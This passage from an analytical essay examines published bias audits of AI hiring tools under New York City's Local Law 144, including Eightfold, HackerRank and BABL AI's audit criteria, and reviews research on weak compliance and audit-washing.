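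Eightfold knew the gender for only 23.8 million records. Gender was missing from another 75.0 million, and race from 85.6 million. The known share has also shrunk since the 2025 audit, from 29% to 24% for gender and from 21% to 15% for race. This hardly matters if the records with missing data resemble the rest, but it could matter a lot if they don't. Suppose half of the records with unknown gender belonged to women, and 45% of those women scored at or above the median, compared with 65% of the men. Adding them would bring the overall rates to about 49% for women and 64% for men, and the impact ratio to 0.77. There is no evidence that the records with missing data look like this, but the audit can't rule it out.

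The figures also combine different jobs, which can hide serious gaps, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. Since nobody recorded who was qualified, nobody can tell from the audit whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. But it also writes that women outscored men in every racial and ethnic group, while in its own table Asian women scored at or above the median 62.1% of the time and Asian men 64.1%.

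AI Interviewer had far less real data. The software questions candidates aloud, transcribes their answers and has a language model score the transcript. The gender data covered 1,250 men and 395 women, whose scoring rates were nearly equal, and another 1,235 people of unknown gender. For race, Eightfold had a language model play the candidates. Eightfold gave the model 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive", and signalled race only through names, which a language model had also produced. Each of the seven groups had 238 interviews.

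The scoring rates ran from 65.1% for Native American candidates to 67.6% for Black candidates, a difference of six interviews out of 238. This suggests that the software does not react strongly to names. The test can't show much about how the software treats real people of different races, who may differ in accent, dialect or work history. For example, the software may transcribe some accents less accurately than others, which a test based on names can't detect. A larger gap would also have been hard to interpret, because the model playing the candidate might have answered differently under another name. With samples this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points between two groups, if the interviews were independent.

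BABL AI draws special attention to the artificial data in its opening letter. It warns that these interviews may differ from real ones, which makes the results more uncertain, but it did not modify its opinion. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) clearly labels the artificial results and explains how the company made them, but leaves out the auditor's warning about the added uncertainty.

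HackerRank's system takes webcam pictures of job candidates during a test and flags possible cheating. It raises a flag if it finds no face in 90% of the pictures, two or more faces in any one picture, or different faces at different times. HackerRank had no self-declared labels from past use, so it tested the system on a public collection of face photographs. The system flagged essentially none of them, and every group got a rate of 1.000.

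The collection was an easy test because every photograph in it shows a face that software had already found. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) explain in *FairFace* that they built it by running face detection on a large set of mostly Flickr images. If face detectors tend to miss dark-skinned people in poor light, pictures of them are less likely to be in the collection. Three crowd workers judged the race of each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. HackerRank's results table appears to combine four of the seven remaining groups (Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern) under "Asian".

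The sample size is also unclear. HackerRank says it used 100 randomly chosen images per category, but the table lists 2,000 for each combination of gender and original racial group. A system that flags none of 100 images could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, compared with about 0.15% if it flags none of 2,000.

BABL AI cautions that the data were limited in amount and quality, and the dataset criterion has a note about "significant limitations" with recommended improvements. BABL AI also argues that the test understates how well candidates would do, because a real flag requires problems in several pictures. This is true of the missing-face check, the only one with reported results, but the extra-face check flags a candidate after one bad picture. With 50 pictures per candidate and one independent error in every 1,000 pictures, the extra-face check would wrongly flag about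 5% of honest candidates.

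## Governance and the limits of an outside review

Software can do well on every bias test and still harm applicants if the people using it misunderstand it. Suppose the résumé software gives an applicant a score of 62, meaning she ranks above 62% of the other applicants. A recruiter who reads this as a poor exam mark may reject her. Much of the advice that Hasan and colleagues give to organisations is meant to prevent such mistakes.

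They start with openness about the technology, and distinguish four kinds of transparency:

| Kind of transparency | What people can find out | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The algorithm's inputs and outputs, the type of model, its code | People who develop, improve or deploy it |
| Explainability | Why the algorithm produced a particular output | People who develop, improve or deploy it |
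| Use | That an algorithm is in use, and for what purpose | End users and the public |
| Data use and collection | Which data the organisation collects, how long it keeps them and why | End users and the public |

Hasan and colleagues see good reasons to keep some details of the architecture from the public. Publishing them could give away trade secrets or help people game the software, and most users would find them confusing. Even experts can often explain an algorithm's output only partially and approximately. Hasan and colleagues think an unexplainable algorithm may still be acceptable if someone has verified that it is highly reliable, for example in diagnosing a disease. But they want organisations to favour more transparency for their own experts, and to scrutinise any system that even those experts can't explain.

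This division serves a rejected applicant poorly. She may know that an algorithm ranked her and which data it used, but not whether it misread her résumé. To challenge the decision, she needs some explanation of the output. Hasan and colleagues treat such explanation mainly as a matter for experts, although they accept that accountability or the law may sometimes require it.

Disclosure alone isn't enough, because users often ignore or misread it. Hasan and colleagues recommend clear explanations where misunderstandings are likely, so departments have to work out together what users need to know and when. They also recommend training tailored to each role. A vendor's engineers and support staff would learn about the risks in their own work, with firm rules on what they must not do, and would then train the client's staff. Recruiters might have to complete a short module on what the scores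 mean before using the software.

Organisations should also have a clear procedure for deciding whether to use AI in a decision at all. For instance, an employer that gets 20 applications for each job may gain little from ranking software but still take on its risks.

### An ethics officer and a committed client

Hasan and colleagues think organisations must make someone responsible for AI ethics, either a chief AI ethics officer or a committee, mainly because large organisations tend to split the relevant knowledge between teams. At the résumé company, the engineers may know that the software favours unbroken employment, while the support team knows that parents complain about rejections, and neither has told the other. An officer with authority over both teams can make them investigate together. The officer also needs some independence, an understanding of harms beyond legal violations,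 and enough technical vocabulary to talk to developers.

Divisions between departments also hinder outside assessors, who need to talk to developers, users and decision-makers. If one department won't cooperate, they may miss a serious risk. Even a thorough assessment can have no effect if the client doesn't act on it, and many organisations have no department ready to carry out even modest recommendations. Hasan and colleagues therefore want the client to plan who will do what, appoint a responsive project manager and give the assessors access to senior people who can order changes.

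This is sensible advice, but it implies that assessments work best for companies that already want to improve. A company that doesn't want to improve can withhold access or shelve the report, and a hired adviser can do little about it.

### From advice to audit criteria

BABL AI later wrote some of this advice into its criteria for audits under Local Law 144. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, set out the criteria and the reasoning behind them. All six authors worked for BABL AI, and four of them had co-written the 2022 paper. The city requires only an analysis of disparate impact, meaning unequal results for different groups whether or not anyone intended them. BABL AI also asks for evidence about governance and risk:

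| Criterion | Evidence the company must provide |
|---|---|
| An accountable party | A committee, or at least one person, owns and manages the risks of disparate impact |
| Defined duties | The duties include monitoring these risks, and the party has influence over changes to the product |
| Duties carried out | The party was already doing its job before the audit began |
| A completed risk assessment | The assessment is less than a year old when the auditor issues the report |
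| Identified risks | The company has looked for bias at every stage, from design to use, and knows whom its decisions could affect |
| Evaluated risks | The company has rated the risks from several stakeholders' perspectives and justified the ratings |

The extra criteria exist because impact ratios depend on choices the company has made. Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that displays candidates page by page, so recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. If the company's risk assessment mentions this, the auditor checking the ratios should ask whether it was considered in calculating them. With 400 candidates and 20 to a page, someone who scores above the median could still be as far back as page ten.

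BABL AI had asked the city to require something similar of every auditor, but the city still required only the ratios. In *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, Brown (2022) wrote that biased results often came from how employers configured a tool or how users read its scores, and asked for at least a minimal risk assessment. The firm stood to gain from such a rule, but the point about configuration is sound, as Filippi and colleagues' results for different pass marks showed.

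The criteria cover much less than the 2022 advice. A company can meet them without training recruiters, explaining the software to applicants or having a good reason to use it. The accountable party has to deal only with disparate impact, so nobody has to be responsible for other risks such as privacy. The criteria also don't require the party to have been working for any minimum period, so a committee formed shortly before the audit might qualify.

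### What a pass establishes

Under BABL AI's criteria, the company tests its own system and the auditor verifies those tests, rather than testing the system directly by, for instance, running résumés through the software. The company submits its results and supporting documents, and the auditor decides whether they meet each criterion. The auditor also checks that the evidence is genuine, perhaps by inspecting message logs or watching the company repeat a calculation.

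Testing the software directly and verifying the company's own testing can give different results. Suppose the software rejected 500 applicants because it couldn't read their files, and the company left them out of its dataset. Repeating the company's calculation would produce the same misleadingly favorable ratio. An auditor who ran the original files through the software would probably notice the failures, but an auditor verifying the company's work would have to ask how it had put the dataset together to find them. BABL AI's criteria require the company to justify its dataset, which gives a careful auditor a reason to ask.

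Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. They chose verification partly because it is efficient when a company already has a testing team, and partly because auditors who run the tests would be judging their own work. Self-review is a real problem, but a second auditor could review the tests, and a company testing its own product has a stronger interest in the result than an auditor does. The 2022 paper's assessments combined direct testing with verification. Brown (2022), in *Local Law 144 of 2021*, asked the city whether verification would be enough for a bias audit.

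A pass means that the company's evidence satisfied the auditor on the criteria, not that the software treats groups equally. If a group's impact ratio is below 0.80, BABL AI's criteria require the company to justify the disadvantage, but the company can still pass. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a pass, so an employer can publish a bad result and still meet the audit requirement.

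### What happened when audits became compulsory

Few employers published an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about automated tools. Only 11 employers had published both.

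This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two could use the same tool and reach opposite answers. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or simply isn't covered by it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. In a further set of *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, Brown (2023) had warned the city that employers could claim a typical hiring tool was exempt just because recruiters saw other information alongside its score.

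A longer search found more audits, but still not many. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits, including audits from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. BABL AI carried out the audits in 16% of the reports. Audits are due every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

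The published audits may also be the more favourable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. In the later and larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Part of the difference is that the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, and a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios for sex, race and their combinations. If low ratios were as rare as in the first study and scattered at random, over a third of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one.

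Auditors suspected that the worst results stayed private. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Wright and colleagues, who worked alongside them, report that some interviewees thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, broke the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason not to publish, since a low ratio could help an applicant sue, and a federal case could cost far more than the city's fines.

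The interviews also revealed problems with the data. Vendors hold much of what an auditor needs, but the law places duties only on employers, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split between men and women.

Gerchick and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the published reports. Some audits used applicant scores from a random-number function, which can't show how a tool treats anyone. In 83% of audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed for each group that every applicant with missing data belonged to it and that the tool had rejected them all. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.80, compared with 28% when the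 researchers assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to its 311 helpline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and plans to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

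These studies don't show that compulsory audits must fail, because New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them and then hardly checked. A stricter law might do better. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all audits on one public website. This would make missing and withdrawn reports much easier to spot.

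### Audit-washing

A company can pay for a review, advertise it and change nothing. Critics call this audit-washing, because the review distracts from the harms it was supposed to prevent, or even helps to excuse them. Gerchick and colleagues cite a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

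Competition between auditors adds to the problem, because a company that dislikes BABL AI's questions about governance can hire a firm that only calculates ratios. Lam and colleagues admit that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that an auditor with strict rules on independence may lose business. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Its standards may have been low, but companies may also have fixed their problems during the audit or chosen not to publish failed audits. Auditors could help readers judge between these explanations by publishing how many of their audits end in a fail or stop early.

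Hasan and colleagues answer that independence and cooperation have different uses, and that assessors who give up some independence can help a client make deeper changes. Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted both. One said clients needed help managing their data before anyone could audit them properly, while others thought giving such help disqualified an auditor. In June 2022 Brown had asked the city to settle whether one firm could advise and audit the same client. That October, Brown suggested borrowing from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American law that restricts what else financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The city tightened its rules on independence, but auditors were still arguing about paid advice after the law took effect.

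The answer is convincing for a company that uses an assessment privately to improve its product. It is much less convincing when the company shows the assessment to customers as proof of fairness. Under the 2022 procedure, the client and the assessors agree beforehand which parts to publish, so they could agree to publish the test results but not the recommendations. A contract could prevent this by requiring the client to publish the recommendations and, a year later, a list of those it had carried out.

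There is a little evidence that reviews change what companies do. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the New York law had got clients thinking about responsible AI. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. Neither study measured whether applicants were better off.

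### Assessments after the recent laws

Assessments are probably still the main way of examining the wider effects of algorithms, though most go unpublished and nobody can count them. New York City's compulsory audits are too narrow to replace them. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Employers may well want an adviser's help to comply, but neither rule requires an audit. The New York City Council has ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (*A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), a broader subject than the city's bias audits cover.
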